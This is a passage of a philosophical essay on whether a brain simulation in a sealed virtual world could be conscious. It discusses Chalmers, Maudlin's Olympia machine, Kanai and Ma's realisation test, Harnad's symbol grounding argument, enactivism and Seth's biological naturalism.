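Chalmers takes up this question to account for people who are blind, deaf and completely paralysed, who have minds but almost no input or output. His first answer is to move the boundary inward and count stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as input. These people rarely receive such input, but if they did, their inner states would change in complicated ways. His second answer is to drop inputs from the description altogether. Even without them, an automaton whose states have many interacting parts is safe from Putnam's argument, because so many statements of the form "if this neuron were in a different state, then that one would be too" are true of it.

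Both answers apply to a sealed simulation. The simulated brain receives inputs from the virtual world, and different inputs would have changed what it did. A critic could object that calling one part of the program "brain" and another "world" is an interpretation. The second answer avoids this objection because the program as a whole has the right pattern of dependence among billions of parts, wherever anyone draws the line between brain and world. Nor should the simulation need inputs from outside. The physical universe presumably has none, yet the human brains in it carry out definite computations, if any brains do.

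A sealed simulation's computation is still indefinite in one respect. Suppose a circuit produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes AND if a high voltage stands for 1, but OR if it stands for 0. Nothing inside the circuit determines which description is correct, though its connections to the outside might. But someone who thinks experience depends on causal organisation doesn't need to choose, because the voltages affect one another in the same way under either description. Similarly, a brain can have a headache before anybody has settled whether a firing neuron means yes or no. Chalmers leaves meaning out of his definition for a similar reason.

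A system can carry out more than one definite computation at once. The computer on Chalmers's desk was running a text editor and a clock at the same time, and every complex system also carries out many simpler computations. An observer can choose which of these to describe but cannot make a false description true. Chrisley adds that several descriptions could each imply a mental state without conflict, since a person can be happy that it is Friday while believing that it is raining.

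The condition about separate regions is harder for ordinary computers to meet. Many use virtual memory, in which a value can move from one place to another while a pointer keeps track of it, so a simulated neuron might have no region of its own. Chalmers suggests either relaxing the condition or saying that the machine implements a more complicated automaton suitably related to the brain's, but he leaves the choice for later work. A robot controlled by the same computer would have the same problem, so the problem doesn't support the requirement that the environment be the real world.

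### Maudlin's idle machinery

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already raised a different problem for anyone who appeals to what a machine would have done. He assumes that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. If so, an object that never interacts with a machine cannot affect whether the machine has an experience.

Maudlin then describes two machines. The first, Klara, can be any machine that runs the program, but he pictures it as clockwork. It stores its data in a row of water troughs, with a full trough for 1 and an empty one for 0. Running the program on a particular pattern of full and empty troughs is supposed to produce a toothache. Maudlin works out which trough Klara visits at each step of that run and lines the troughs up in that order. Where Klara would return to an earlier trough, he adds a second one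 and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.

The other machine, Olympia, is at first only an arm that travels along the line once, filling and emptying the same troughs that Klara would have. The arm does not respond to anything, and would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. Nobody who thinks consciousness requires a complex computation would say that the arm is conscious.

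Maudlin now puts a float in each trough and connects it by a chain to a copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds still at the corresponding step. If the water in a trough were higher or lower than expected, the float would move, the chain would pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over from the arm. Olympia is therefore running the program, because it would do what the program requires for any starting pattern. But when Olympia starts from the expected pattern, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays motionless.

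Someone who believes consciousness depends on computation must then say that the arm has a toothache only when the copies are behind it, although exactly the same things happen either way. Suppose someone hung a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, touching nothing, so that the copy would jam if it started. On this view, Olympia would no longer be running the program, so the toothache would have to stop. It would also have to stop if the chains became so rusty that they would break if a float pulled on them. Maudlin compares this to a pinball machine, where removing pins that the ball never comes near changes where other balls would have gone but not what happens to this one. Likewise, if a brain behaves identically during two periods, cutting an unused connection before the second should not remove the experience from it.

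In this argument, Maudlin attacks the claim that some Turing machine could be conscious by running a program, which includes Bates's Turing functionalism. The argument doesn't depend on Putnam's claim that a rock runs every program. As *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* points out, Maudlin assumes that the right conditions on what a system would do in other circumstances would rule that out.

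The argument applies equally to machines with outside inputs, because Maudlin can build an Olympia for any program and any finite input. After a robot has spent an afternoon in the street, someone could use a record of its camera input to build an arm and a set of idle copies for that afternoon. The only difference is that for a sealed simulation with no randomness, the builder could work out the whole run beforehand.

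Valerie Hardcastle replied in *Conscious Computations* (1993) that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the computations a machine actually performs. Chalmers wrote in a footnote that Maudlin's questions were very interesting and needed a full, separate treatment. One could also reject the assumption that only present activity matters, but then a toothache could depend on a piece of metal that touches nothing.

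Maudlin recommends a smaller concession to functionalists, which is to require that the parts of the system act on one another during the experience. He has no objection to a conscious brain made of silicon or water pipes, as long as signals pass between its parts. This requirement gives up the claim that running the program is always enough, but it does little to rule out consciousness in an ordinary brain simulation. At each step the computer reads the stored values of the neurons connected to a given neuron and uses them to calculate its next value, so those values affect the result, unlike the frozen copies of Klara.

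Ignoring what would have happened in other circumstances altogether would go too far. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result: over a limited period, every open system goes through the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the particular states the automaton passes through on that occasion. If other circumstances never matter, a functionalist cannot reject the rock by pointing out that it would have gone wrong with different weather. Neighbouring grains in a rock also push on each other, and it is hard to explain why they aren't following the brain's rules without mentioning what they would have done if their states had been different. A satisfactory condition has to exclude both the rock, which has too few of the right dispositions, and Olympia, which has them only because of machinery that never moves.

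### Kanai and Ma's test

Kanai and Ma offer a condition of this kind. What a part would do in other circumstances counts only if the part is active in producing the present state. In a machine that runs the two-part example, the register that holds y is in use at every step, and altering it would change x. Olympia's copies of Klara do not count, because removing them would make no difference to the actual run. Since many neurons are quiet for long periods, the rule needs to specify how inactive a part can be before it counts as idle. A quiet neuron differs from a copy of Klara, though, because its silence helps determine whether the neurons it connects to will fire.

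They build this rule into a relation between a conscious system, B, and a candidate machine, M. It isn't enough that someone interprets M's states as standing for B's, which is all that simulation requires in their terminology. It isn't even enough that some matching of states preserves the steps of the computation. The matched states must be M's own, meaning real differences that affect what M does when something disturbs it. M then "realises" B if one can match their states, inputs, interventions and measurements one to one, so that

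h(Δ<sub>B</sub>(s, a, w)) = Δ<sub>M</sub>(h(s), h(a), h(w)).

Here Δ gives the state that results from starting in state s, making intervention a and supplying inputs w, and h translates from B to M. The equation means that disturbing the brain and then translating the result gives the same state as translating first and then disturbing the machine in the corresponding way. Measurements must also match, including those of the inner parts.

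The two-part example shows how this differs from having the same inputs and outputs. Suppose x is the output, and the system starts with x = 0 and y = 1. If the input stays at 0, the output is 0, 1, 0, 1. If someone also holds y at 0 from the second step onwards, the output becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. Kanai and Ma ask which of several machines have anything that corresponds to holding y.

| Machine | Outputs | What corresponds to holding y at 0 | Realises the example? |
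|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent machine, which reuses one register for x and one for y | Correct for every input | Holding one register | Yes |
| Unfolded circuit, with a new pair of components for every step | Correct up to a fixed number of steps | Holding a different component at each step | Not if a lasting part for y matters |
| Lookup table, which stores an output for every history of inputs | Correct for every input, if the table is large enough | Nothing | No |
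| Recording of one run | Correct only for the recorded run | Nothing | No |

The lookup table gives the right output for every input, but it contains no y that someone could set to 0, only a long list of stored answers. Kanai and Ma allow that a table could pass if its physical workings included parts that behaved like x and y, but it would then be more than a table. Smaller tables don't even give the right output for every input. Chrisley mentions one with three entries that matches the results of a program that calculates spacecraft paths on the three occasions when anyone used the program, but would have no answer on a fourth.

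If a sealed simulation has no random elements, someone could save every state of its first run and play the states back in order. The memory would go through the same states both times, but the simulated neurons' states determine what comes next only in the first run, since during playback the file supplies each state regardless of the last one. Chrisley similarly argues that an animation of a Turing machine on a computer screen isn't a Turing machine, because no picture on the screen produces the next. One could tell the original run from the playback by changing a simulated neuron and seeing whether its neighbours responded. A sealed simulation therefore differs from its own recording in a definite way, even though it receives no signals from outside.

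The unfolded circuit is a harder case because Kanai and Ma leave open whether it matters that a single part carries y from one step to the next. It would matter on a theory in which experience depends on feedback. The answer could also affect ordinary computers, because a program that wrote each new value of y to a new place in memory would look rather like the unfolded circuit. Kanai and Ma do not claim that every digital computer running a brain simulation would pass their test.

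### What the theorem assumes

Kanai and Ma use this relation to state their conditional argument as a theorem: if consciousness depends only on a system's own organisation, and M realises B, then M is conscious if B is. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, since anything that depends only on organisation must be the same in two systems with the same organisation. The hard questions are whether consciousness does depend only on organisation and whether a given machine has the right organisation. Someone who thinks, like Harnad, that feeling resembles heat or motion would reject the first assumption but could accept the rest. A supporter of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of the hardware, could do the same.

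No machine would match a noisy brain exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. Suppose that a small difference in organisation changes experience by at most L times that difference. Then if the machine's organisation is within ε of the brain's, its experience is within Lε of the brain's. This helps only if L is not enormous, and the theorem does not limit how large L can be.

Kanai and Ma include the body and the world in B only under theories in which these are part of the mind, because the relation is meant to compare whatever consciousness depends on. If it required anything else to match, a machine could fail for an irrelevant reason, such as the colour of the walls in the original person's house.

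Suppose first that only the brain matters. The virtual world is then just a source of inputs and need not resemble anywhere the original person has lived. The simulated brain must still be able to respond correctly to every input the original could have received, including those that a modest virtual world never supplies. On a second run, a recording of the virtual world's signals could replace the virtual world itself. If the simulated brain had no randomness and started from the same state, it would make the same movements as before, so the recorded signals would still fit them.

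If the theory does count the world as part of the mind, this recording is no longer good enough, because stopping the virtual finger would not change how the virtual sand felt, whereas in the first run it would have. A copy of a Londoner in one plain virtual room would also fail to match the organisation of a person living in London, so the theorem would not show that the copy was conscious. It would not show that the copy lacked consciousness either, because it gives only a sufficient condition. A living person in a plain physical room is a better comparison, because a simulation that reproduced the organisation of that person and the room together would meet the condition, even though the simulated room was inside the computer.

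Kanai and Ma's conditions do not specify which level of organisation matters for consciousness. A computer running a sealed simulation has several levels, from the switching of its circuits to the interactions of its simulated neurons. If only the circuits matter, the simulated brain's organisation may be irrelevant. Connecting the computer to a robot with a camera would not settle the question, because the computer would still have the same levels. A human brain also has several levels of organisation, including molecules, cells and whole regions, and we cannot work out which one experience depends on just because the person has eyes.

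## Harnad's demand for real sensors

Stevan Harnad makes the most explicit case against a simulated subject in a simulated world. He calls himself a "robotic" functionalist, meaning that he thinks a mind depends on seeing and handling things as well as on processing symbols. He starts from John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which he thinks refutes the view that the right program is enough for a mind. He then asks what a machine would need for the argument not to apply to it.

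### The Chinese Room

Turing proposed in 1950 that we judge machines by their conversation. In Harnad's version of the test, a machine passes if it can exchange letters with people for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell it from a human pen pal. Suppose a program passes in Chinese, and Searle, who knows no Chinese, memorises its rules. The rules tell him what to write in response to symbols he recognises only by their shapes. He can then write letters as good as the computer's without understanding them.

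On Turing functionalism, anything that runs the program understands Chinese, but Searle runs it and doesn't understand Chinese. Searle (1993) argues in *The Failures of Computationalism* that he has the syntax of Chinese but not the semantics, and that no amount of syntax will supply the semantics. A common objection is that the whole system understands Chinese even if Searle doesn't. To answer it, Searle imagines memorising the rules, so that he is the whole system. If anything else then understands Chinese, it must be a second mind that he doesn't know he has. Harnad grants that this is possible, but in *Artificial Life* (Harnad, 1993) he rates it about as likely as someone becoming clairvoyant by memorising symbols.

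*Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992) is an email debate about that second mind. Donald Perlis, a computer scientist, thought a functionalist should expect it. Computers run one program on top of another, and the lower level need not have access to what the upper one is doing. Perlis argued that Searle had put himself at the lower level, like someone who follows rules about dots on a grid and produces brilliant chess without knowing that it is a game. He claimed to have shown only that Searle had assumed there was no second mind, not that there was one. Harnad replied that nobody would be playing chess in that case either, because chess needs a player.

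Patrick Hayes, another computer scientist, denied that Searle was running the program at all. Instructions loaded into a computer physically cause it to change state, whereas Searle reads them, understands them and decides to obey, and he could stop at any time. Searle is like a programmer tracing code on paper to find a mistake. If the rules took control of his brain, Hayes thought, he would fall into something like a trance, and it would then be natural to say that a second person was speaking.

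Ned Block disagreed with Hayes. He argued that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that follows them, and that if Searle snaps "Shut up" at someone who speaks to him in English, he is just a faulty implementation. Harnad also thought it made no difference whether a person or a motor moved the beads of an abacus. A functionalist like Chalmers would have trouble accepting Hayes's reply, since it would also disqualify the clerk who keeps a brain's records on paper.

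Perlis's reply does not have this drawback, and an example from the computer scientist Michael Dyer supports it. In *Intentionality and Computationalism* (1990), Dyer imagines scientists discovering that a tiny, clever creature has been controlling all our neurons by looking up their outputs in a big book, without knowing what the outputs are for. We would hardly conclude that we had never understood English. Harnad (1990) objects in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* that such examples presuppose that neurons only manipulate symbols. But Dyer's example needs only the weaker premise that the ignorance of whoever runs a system is poor evidence about what the system understands, and Searle's argument relies on that evidence.

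So a functionalist can escape the Chinese Room without sensors by accepting an awkward consequence. Harnad himself says the Chinese Room is an argument from plausibility, not a proof. He has a second argument for sensors, though, which doesn't depend on Searle's testimony.

### Symbol grounding

Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese could go from entry to entry for ever without finding out what any of them meant. Harnad thinks the symbols in a computer are in the same position. We can interpret them as being about cats and mats, but the interpretation is ours, as it is with the words in a book. What he calls the symbol grounding problem is how to give symbols a meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter.

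Harnad's proposed solution in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) is a hybrid system that learns to sort things into categories from sensory input and attaches names to the categories. Other symbols can then get their meanings from combinations of those names. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn what a zebra is from a description.

Harnad therefore wants a harder test than letter-writing. To pass his Total Turing Test, a robot must do everything a person can do, with objects as well as words, and what it says must fit what it does. It must be able to talk about a cat on a mat, and also to find the cat and lift it off. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad calls the letter-writing test T2 and the Total Turing Test T3, and adds a T4 for machines that are also like us inside. He regards T3 as ordinary scientific rigour, and says that an engineer trying to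 work out how cars function would get nowhere by settling for a model without moving parts.

Dyer thinks letters can already test for grounding. One could ask the machine to reach behind its neck with its right hand and say how much of the left side of its face it can touch, or ask how the sound changes when it splashes bathwater with a more tightly cupped hand. To answer well, the machine would have to control a body, simulate one or imagine one. Such answers would be good evidence of a detailed inner model of necks and bathwater, but they wouldn't satisfy Harnad, who objects that nothing connects the model to the real things.

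### What Searle cannot imitate

A machine that sees is harder for Searle to take over than one that writes letters. He could leave the camera in place and carry out only the symbol manipulation that follows, but then he would be running only part of the system, so it would be unsurprising if he reported seeing nothing. Or he could also do the camera's job by looking at the scene himself, but then he would see it. Harnad concludes that even a simple light sensor is immune to the Chinese Room argument, because turning light into signals is a physical process that a program can describe without performing.

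Others had already answered Searle by putting the program into a robot. In *Searle, Turing, Symbols, Categories* (Harnad, 1986), a summary posted to the discussion network Usenet, Harnad complained that they had added robotic abilities "as an arbitrary extra constraint". He called his own version principled because it followed from the fact that no symbol manipulation can do what a transducer does. He drew this distinction between principled and ad hoc requirements twelve years before Finney's exchange with Bates.

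Searle made the same charge against Harnad, calling his appeal to transducers "ad hoc and ill motivated". In Searle's view, the Chinese Room argument works against anything that could run on any hardware, so Harnad added transducers because they couldn't. Searle thought that nothing about how brains produce thought had led Harnad to add them.

Searle seems to be right on this point, because a thing's immunity to one refutation is no evidence that it has a mind. A furnace is immune too, since Searle can't heat a house by following rules, and so is the light sensor that opens a supermarket door. The argument shows that Searle's test for understanding doesn't work on robots, but not that transducers contribute anything to a mind. The case for transducers therefore has to rest on grounding.

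The two arguments also support different requirements. Immunity to Searle requires some part of the system to do something other than manipulate symbols, no matter what that part is connected to. Grounding requires a connection between the symbols and the things they are about, which can be made of anything. MacLennan, in *Grounding analog computers*, agrees with Harnad that a machine's states get their meaning from its relation to the physical environment, but denies that it matters whether the machine works with continuous or discrete quantities. A robot picking real apples satisfies both requirements, but in a virtual world a system can satisfy one without the other.

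### Four verdicts

Dyer (1993), in *Computationalism, Neural Networks and Minds, Analog or Otherwise*, raises two objections. In the first, "Out of Sight, Out of Mind", someone builds a machine that can read and understand Harnad's paper, then disconnects its eyes and other sensors. On Harnad's view, the machine would then stop having a mind. The second is a "Virtual Reality" rebuttal much like Finney's, in which a computer generates the machine's entire sensory world and the machine needs only simulated transducers.

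Harnad's response to Dyer sorts the possible combinations of subject and world.

| Subject | In the physical world | In a virtual world |
|---|---|---|
| Living person | Has a mind | Has a mind |
| Robot with real sensors and full human abilities | Has a mind | Has a mind |
| Simulated robot | Cannot occur, since it has no sensors | Has no mind |

A brain simulation that controls a robot belongs in the second row if the robot really has the full range of human abilities. Harnad objects only when both the subject and the world are virtual. In that case, he writes, all that is left is the Cheshire cat's smile. The other cases avoid his objection because real energy hits a real sensor surface.

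Harnad therefore requires physical sensors but not a physical world. In his view, a robot that spends its whole life watching a computed street on a screen can have a mind, because the light from the screen is real. That light comes from outside the computation, so he still requires physical surroundings of a kind, but a screen is enough. He would reject Finney's proposal because the brain is simulated and has no sensors of its own, and a real street would not help it without them.

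Three years earlier he had seemed to want more. He wrote in 1990 that grounding requires a causal connection between symbols and their real objects, and a robot facing a screen has no such connection with apples. The two statements are consistent if what counts is the robot's ability to recognise and pick up real apples, whether or not any are around. This reading also fits Harnad's remark to his students in 2000 that there are no rules about how a robot's symbols become grounded or about their actual history. On this reading, the symbols of a robot finished this morning and put straight in front of a screen would be grounded, provided it had those abilities.

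The light does not seem to contribute anything, though. In the robot's case, a computer turns data about a virtual apple into light, and a camera turns the light back into data. In a sealed simulation, the data go directly to the simulated brain. Both sets of symbols are connected only to a virtual apple, so if grounding depends on being connected to the right things, the robot's symbols seem no better grounded than the simulated brain's. Harnad can point out that the robot could turn away from the screen and pick up a real apple. But a simulated brain could do the same if someone connected it to a robot, and it is not obvious why an unused ability should count only when the hardware for it is already attached.

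### Boardman's robot

In late May 2000, James Grady, a student on Harnad's course list, asked whether the program from a robot that had passed T3 would be any less of a mind if it ran in a virtual world. Harnad answered that this was "straight back to T2". A few days later, Boardman sent the same list the case of a robot whose sensors and limbs are replaced by a simulated environment. This case is harder to dismiss because the robot has passed T3 and so, on Harnad's view, starts out with a mind.

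Harnad asked in reply why Boardman had removed only the external parts that don't compute, since the robot would also have such parts inside it. He argued that removing them all would leave only a symbol system without grounding. He thought the same was true of people, and that removing everything in a person except symbol manipulation would certainly kill them.

Boardman replied that evening that he had a slightly different case in mind, a central computer running realistic simulations of neurons, with motors and sensors attached. People can live with artificial parts such as cochlear implants, and he supposed that a brain in a jar would survive if it had a blood supply. Why would the robot's symbols lose their grounding if simulated limbs in a simulated world replaced the real ones?

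Boardman's robot is a brain simulation with a body, and Harnad doubts that such a robot could pass T3. He thinks the brain mostly does transduction and other analogue work, and that a digital computer with simple sensors attached would probably fail. But he also accepts that a computer can simulate almost any physical process, so a fast and accurate enough simulation of the brain's analogue work should send the right commands to the robot's limbs. The simulation might be too slow, as Dennett feared, but that would be a practical failure. If the robot did pass, Harnad would have to attribute a mind to it as readily as to any other robot that passed, because he insists on "real TTT-capacity, no more, no less."

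In his response to Dyer, Harnad accepted that if a symbol-manipulator with trivial transducers could pass, removing the transducers would "turn the mental lights off". He thought this no stranger than the belief that a computer simulating planets would acquire a mind if someone reconfigured it to simulate a pen pal. Functionalists can answer that reconfiguring the computer changes almost everything that happens in it, whereas replacing the sensors with Boardman's simulated environment changes nothing in the processor, because the environment sends the same signals.

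The same difficulty arises without a virtual world. Suppose the engineers cover the robot's sensors but leave them attached, so they send only a blank signal. The robot keeps all its abilities and presumably its mind, as a person does in the dark. The engineers then unplug the sensors and feed the processor the same blank signal from a box. If Harnad is right, the robot stops having a mind when the engineers unplug the sensors and has one again when they reconnect them. Yet the processor's input stays the same, so if the robot were adding up a column of figures, it would finish the sum either way.

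People who lose their sight or hearing go on thinking, so the human case doesn't support the idea that a mind stops when its sensors do. Harnad can explain this by pointing to the analogue activity that remains behind the eyes and ears. But then the activity inside the brain is important, and the sensor surface matters much less than he says. A robot with a digital brain would also lack that analogue activity, however good its cameras, yet it would have a mind by the standard of T3. If such a robot could pass T3, it is difficult for Harnad to require the right inner processes and also accept ability alone as enough.

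Dyer adds that a computer is also made of transducers, since every element in its circuits transforms energy. Harnad calls this true but irrelevant, because a machine built to manipulate symbols is the wrong kind of device for thinking, just as it is for flying. He may be right, but his claim is about hardware and does not depend on whether the environment is virtual.

### Grounding in a simulated room

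Dyer proposes simulating the sensors along with everything else. His simulated robot stands in a simulated room, looking at a chair. The program computes the signals that real eyes and muscles would have sent to the robot's brain, and updates them whenever the robot moves. Dyer says the robot is grounded in this simulated environment, whether the room's physics is like ours or quite different.

Harnad answers that "simulated environments can only produce simulated grounding", as simulated aeroplanes only produce simulated flight. This assumes that grounding is like flight rather than like addition, which a simulation really does perform. Harnad himself describes grounding as a connection that holds without an interpreter. In Dyer's room, the data for the chair change the data for the eye whether or not anyone is watching the machine, and the robot's next movement changes the eye's data again.

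Harnad would say that only we call one set of data a chair and the other an eye. In the 1992 symposium he recommends encrypting such systems into codes we can't read, so that we stop projecting meanings onto them, and restoring the meanings only so far as the system has causal connections with real objects. Encryption would hide that any of the data was meant to be a chair, but one part of the machine would still respond to another and act on it, and a patient investigator could discover this. Whether this interaction is enough for grounding depends on whether the robot's symbols can be about something inside the computer. They can if Chalmers is right that virtual objects are real data structures. Harnad's comparison with aeroplanes gives no independent reason to deny that they can.

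### Meaning or experience

Searle is conscious in the Chinese Room but doesn't understand Chinese, so a conclusion about consciousness requires a further step. Harnad supplies one in his response to Searle. He says there is something it is like to think that the cat is on the mat, and without that feeling the thought would have no meaning. In his view, only minds have meaningful states, and the meaning comes entirely from the states' subjective quality. Harnad (2008), in *There is Only One Mind/Body Problem*, likewise tries to reunite the problem of experience with the problem of how thoughts can be about things, two problems that philosophers usually treat separately.

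Suppose Harnad is right that nothing has meaning without experience. Then a system that feels nothing means nothing by its symbols. It doesn't follow that a system with ungrounded symbols feels nothing, but the demand for sensors depends on that inference. Even if all meaning requires experience, some experience might not require meaning. A headache, for example, needn't be about anything, so a simulated brain with ungrounded symbols might be unable to think about apples and still have a headache.

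Harnad himself distinguishes grounding from experience. In *Harnad responds*, he writes that "grounding does not equal meaning," because a robot could pass T3 and still experience nothing. He holds that grounding is necessary for thought, though perhaps not sufficient. But his main reason for thinking it necessary, the argument from the dictionary, concerns how symbols come to be about things. His demand for real sensors is principled as a requirement on meaning, because he can say what an ungrounded system lacks and he applies the same standard to people. He has no comparable account of what sensors do for feeling, only a "hope" that a system with the full set of human abilities will also have a mind.

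One could apply the Chinese Room argument directly to experience by replacing Chinese with a headache. Searle memorises a simulation of a brain that has a headache, works through it neuron by neuron, and reports that his head feels fine. Perlis would reply, as before, that Searle is the wrong person to ask. If we trusted the report anyway, it would suggest that no program is enough to produce a headache, but it would give us no reason to think that adding a camera would help.

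## Theories that require a living body or the right hardware

Some theories tie consciousness to something that an ordinary computer lacks whatever program it runs, such as a living body or the right physical wiring. Their supporters deny that a sealed simulation is conscious, but their reasons may be unrelated to its virtual surroundings. To find out, we can ask them whether a digital brain simulation would become conscious if it had real surroundings, such as a street it explored with a robot body, and whether a living brain would become unconscious if its surroundings were virtual. A functionalist who holds the real-world requirement should answer yes to both questions.

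### The vat as a body

On the enactive view, consciousness is something a whole organism does in keeping itself alive and dealing with its surroundings. Thompson and Cosmelli, in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, defend this against the more common view that the brain alone determines what a person experiences. Supporters of the common view often argue that a brain in a vat would have the same experiences as before if it received the right signals, so the body is inessential. Thompson and Cosmelli respond by asking what engineers would have to build to make this work.

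The brain would have to float in a fluid that carried away its waste, and it would need a blood supply. A drop in that supply can cause dizziness, as when someone stands up quickly. The supply to each region would also have to keep up with that region's activity, so a steady flow would not be enough. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) also note in *Embodiment or Envatment?* that a living brain can raise its own blood glucose by making the adrenal glands release hormones, while the pancreas releases less insulin. The vat would need counterparts of these organs, and the brain would have to control them.

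Much of the brain's activity starts within the brain, so no outside operator could work out in advance what it would need. The vat would have to respond to the brain from moment to moment while the brain regulated the vat. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that any vat able to keep a brain working normally would be a substitute body. By a body they mean a system, made of any material, that sustains itself and controls its own sensing and moving. They leave open whether a cruder vat that imitated the body's signals less well could support some kind of consciousness.

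### Cause or constituent

Ned Block accepts that experience depends on the body, but he distinguishes what causes an experience from what constitutes it. An oven causes a loaf to rise without being part of the loaf. Similarly, Block thinks that the body helps to cause a brain state, and that this state alone constitutes the experience. On his view, the same state would bring the same experience however it came about. He gives the example of a brain that forms by chance from drifting particles and has the experience for as long as it is in the right state.

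Thompson and Cosmelli see no scientific reason to think such a brain would experience anything. They compare it to a stomach outside a body, which might go through the same internal states as one digesting a meal but would not be digesting anything. The comparison illustrates their view but doesn't support it, because Block denies that experience is like digestion in this respect.

Thompson and Cosmelli have a better argument, which is that Block's line is hard to draw. When all the parts of a system affect one another, it is hard to single out some of them as the experience and call the rest support. The philosopher Jesse Prinz thought the evidence already favoured the brain. Nobody has found cells outside the brain that vary in step with what a person experiences, and people who have lost a limb can still feel pain in the missing limb. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that the people in these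 studies were already conscious. The studies may show which brain activity distinguishes seeing a face from seeing a house, but they do not show what makes a creature conscious at all. Being conscious at all seems to depend on deeper structures such as the brainstem, which also help to regulate the body.

The philosopher Andy Clark sided with Block for a different reason. Experience may require groups of neurons to fire within a millisecond of each other, and Clark argued that bodily movement is too slow to take part in that. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that this would make fast brain activity necessary for experience without making it sufficient. They add that being awake is a background state that changes much more slowly than what a person sees.

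These replies weaken the case for the brain alone, but they do not show that the rest of the body is a constituent of experience. The brainstem, which is part of the brain, regulates the heart, but that does not make the heart part of an experience. Thompson and Cosmelli even allow that people in the same brain state might always have the same experience. They argue that nobody could keep a brain in that state without a body, so a good explanation of consciousness has to include both. This is plausible for living brains, but a programmer can hold a simulated brain's states fixed while replacing the simulated body with a recording of its signals. Block's distinction therefore has a clear use in a simulation, even if it has none in biology.

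### Whether a simulated body would do

On the enactive view, a brain simulation that controls an ordinary robot would not be conscious, because the robot does not sustain itself. It has cameras and motors in a real street, but people charge its battery and replace its parts. The view also implies that a living person would stay conscious in virtual reality, because their body would keep breathing and regulating itself. Thompson and Cosmelli might deny that this person was perceiving anything, since they think perception is a relation with the world, but they also count dreaming as an activity of a living body.

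They come closer to requiring the real world when they say that the brain in the vat needs sense organs and limbs that are "real (synthetic, not virtual)". Like Dennett, they think no computer could calculate the right sensations fast enough. They also point out that every signal upsets the chemical balance that keeps the brain alive, so the equipment that stimulates the brain has to work together with the equipment that restores the balance. Both reasons concern living tissue and don't apply to a simulated brain, which a program can pause without harming it.

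Thompson and Cosmelli define a body by its organisation, so a simulated body might seem to qualify. Sandberg and Bostrom's design already includes a body simulator, and a more detailed version could have blood, glands and hormones for the simulated brain to regulate. The obvious objection is that such a body only appears to sustain itself, since the computer would keep running even if the simulated heart stopped and the simulated person died.

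The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is more open to virtual bodies. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) is mainly about chatbots that have bodies in virtual worlds. He starts from Wittgenstein's idea that words such as "pain" get their meaning from how people use them in a shared life. We speak of others as conscious because we meet them in the same world, where we can point at things, pass them to one another and see what hurts. For less familiar candidates, Shanahan asks whether anyone could arrange such a meeting, as people do when they put on scuba gear to meet an octopus.

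One of Shanahan's examples closely resembles a sealed simulation. Explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon, and scientists discover that it is running two programs. One simulates a world of objects, and the other controls one of those objects as its body. Engineers then work out how to add another object to this world and control it from outside, which allows a person to meet the creature inside. Shanahan leaves open whether the creature is conscious. To judge, people would have to spend time with it, see whether it pursued goals and coped with unfamiliar objects, and study how it worked. They could approach the question much as they do with an octopus.

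Shanahan requires only that the meeting be possible. Brains in vats, uploaded minds and people in sensory deprivation tanks satisfy this requirement because someone could reconnect the brain, download the mind or pull the person out of the tank. By this standard, a simulated brain with a virtual body can be a candidate for consciousness without leaving its virtual world, because visitors can enter that world and meet it.

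However, Shanahan denies that there is any fact about whether something is conscious beyond what its behaviour and workings make public. Someone who thinks there is such a fact will take his condition to be about when we can sensibly call something conscious. On that view, if the creature in the cube was in pain before the engineers found a way in, it would have been in pain even if there had been no way in.

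### Being alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He takes the name "biological naturalism" from Searle.

As part of his case, Seth attacks the neuron-replacement arguments. They require a chip that does whatever a neuron does, which he thinks is much harder than it sounds. For example, some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. Seth also borrows the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, which carries messages between neurons and passes straight through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would therefore have to detect it at an enormous number of places. If the chips could not do such things, the patient's behaviour would change during the operation, and it would not be surprising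 if their experience changed too.

These examples make the operation less likely to work, but they are less of a problem for a simulation. A chip in a living brain has to deal with real nitric oxide, whereas a program can calculate how simulated nitric oxide spreads, though this takes more computing. Seth replies that such calculations are usually approximate. More fundamentally, he argues that even an exact simulation would be certain to produce experience only if computation is enough for it. He therefore needs a positive reason to think that life matters for consciousness.

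He finds one in predictive processing, a family of theories on which perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The brain predicts these signals, compares its predictions with the signals that arrive and corrects them. It also makes predictions about the inside of the body, mainly to control it. When someone stands up, for example, their blood pressure has to rise briefly to keep them from fainting. Seth suggests that emotions and moods depend on these predictions about the body. That would explain why they feel good or bad, while visual experience is mostly of objects laid out in space.

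Regulation also happens within cells. Every cell keeps rebuilding its own parts and its boundary, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Computers do not do this. Seth connects autopoiesis with perception through the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. According to this principle, anything that holds itself together can be described as keeping a quantity called free energy low. Under certain assumptions, free energy measures how far a system's sensory signals differ from its predictions. On this view, a cell staying alive and a brain correcting a perception are doing the same kind of thing. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute the principle's larger claims, including how it relates to the energy that cells use.

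Seth distinguishes the modest conclusion that we cannot understand human experience without considering that we are organisms that have to stay alive from the stronger one, which he favours, that consciousness itself depends on living material. His evidence mostly supports the modest conclusion. Even if a mood feels as it does because it helps to regulate a body, something without a metabolism might still have some kind of experience. He also points out that every conscious system we know of is alive, but they all have evolved brains too, so we cannot tell from these cases which shared feature matters.

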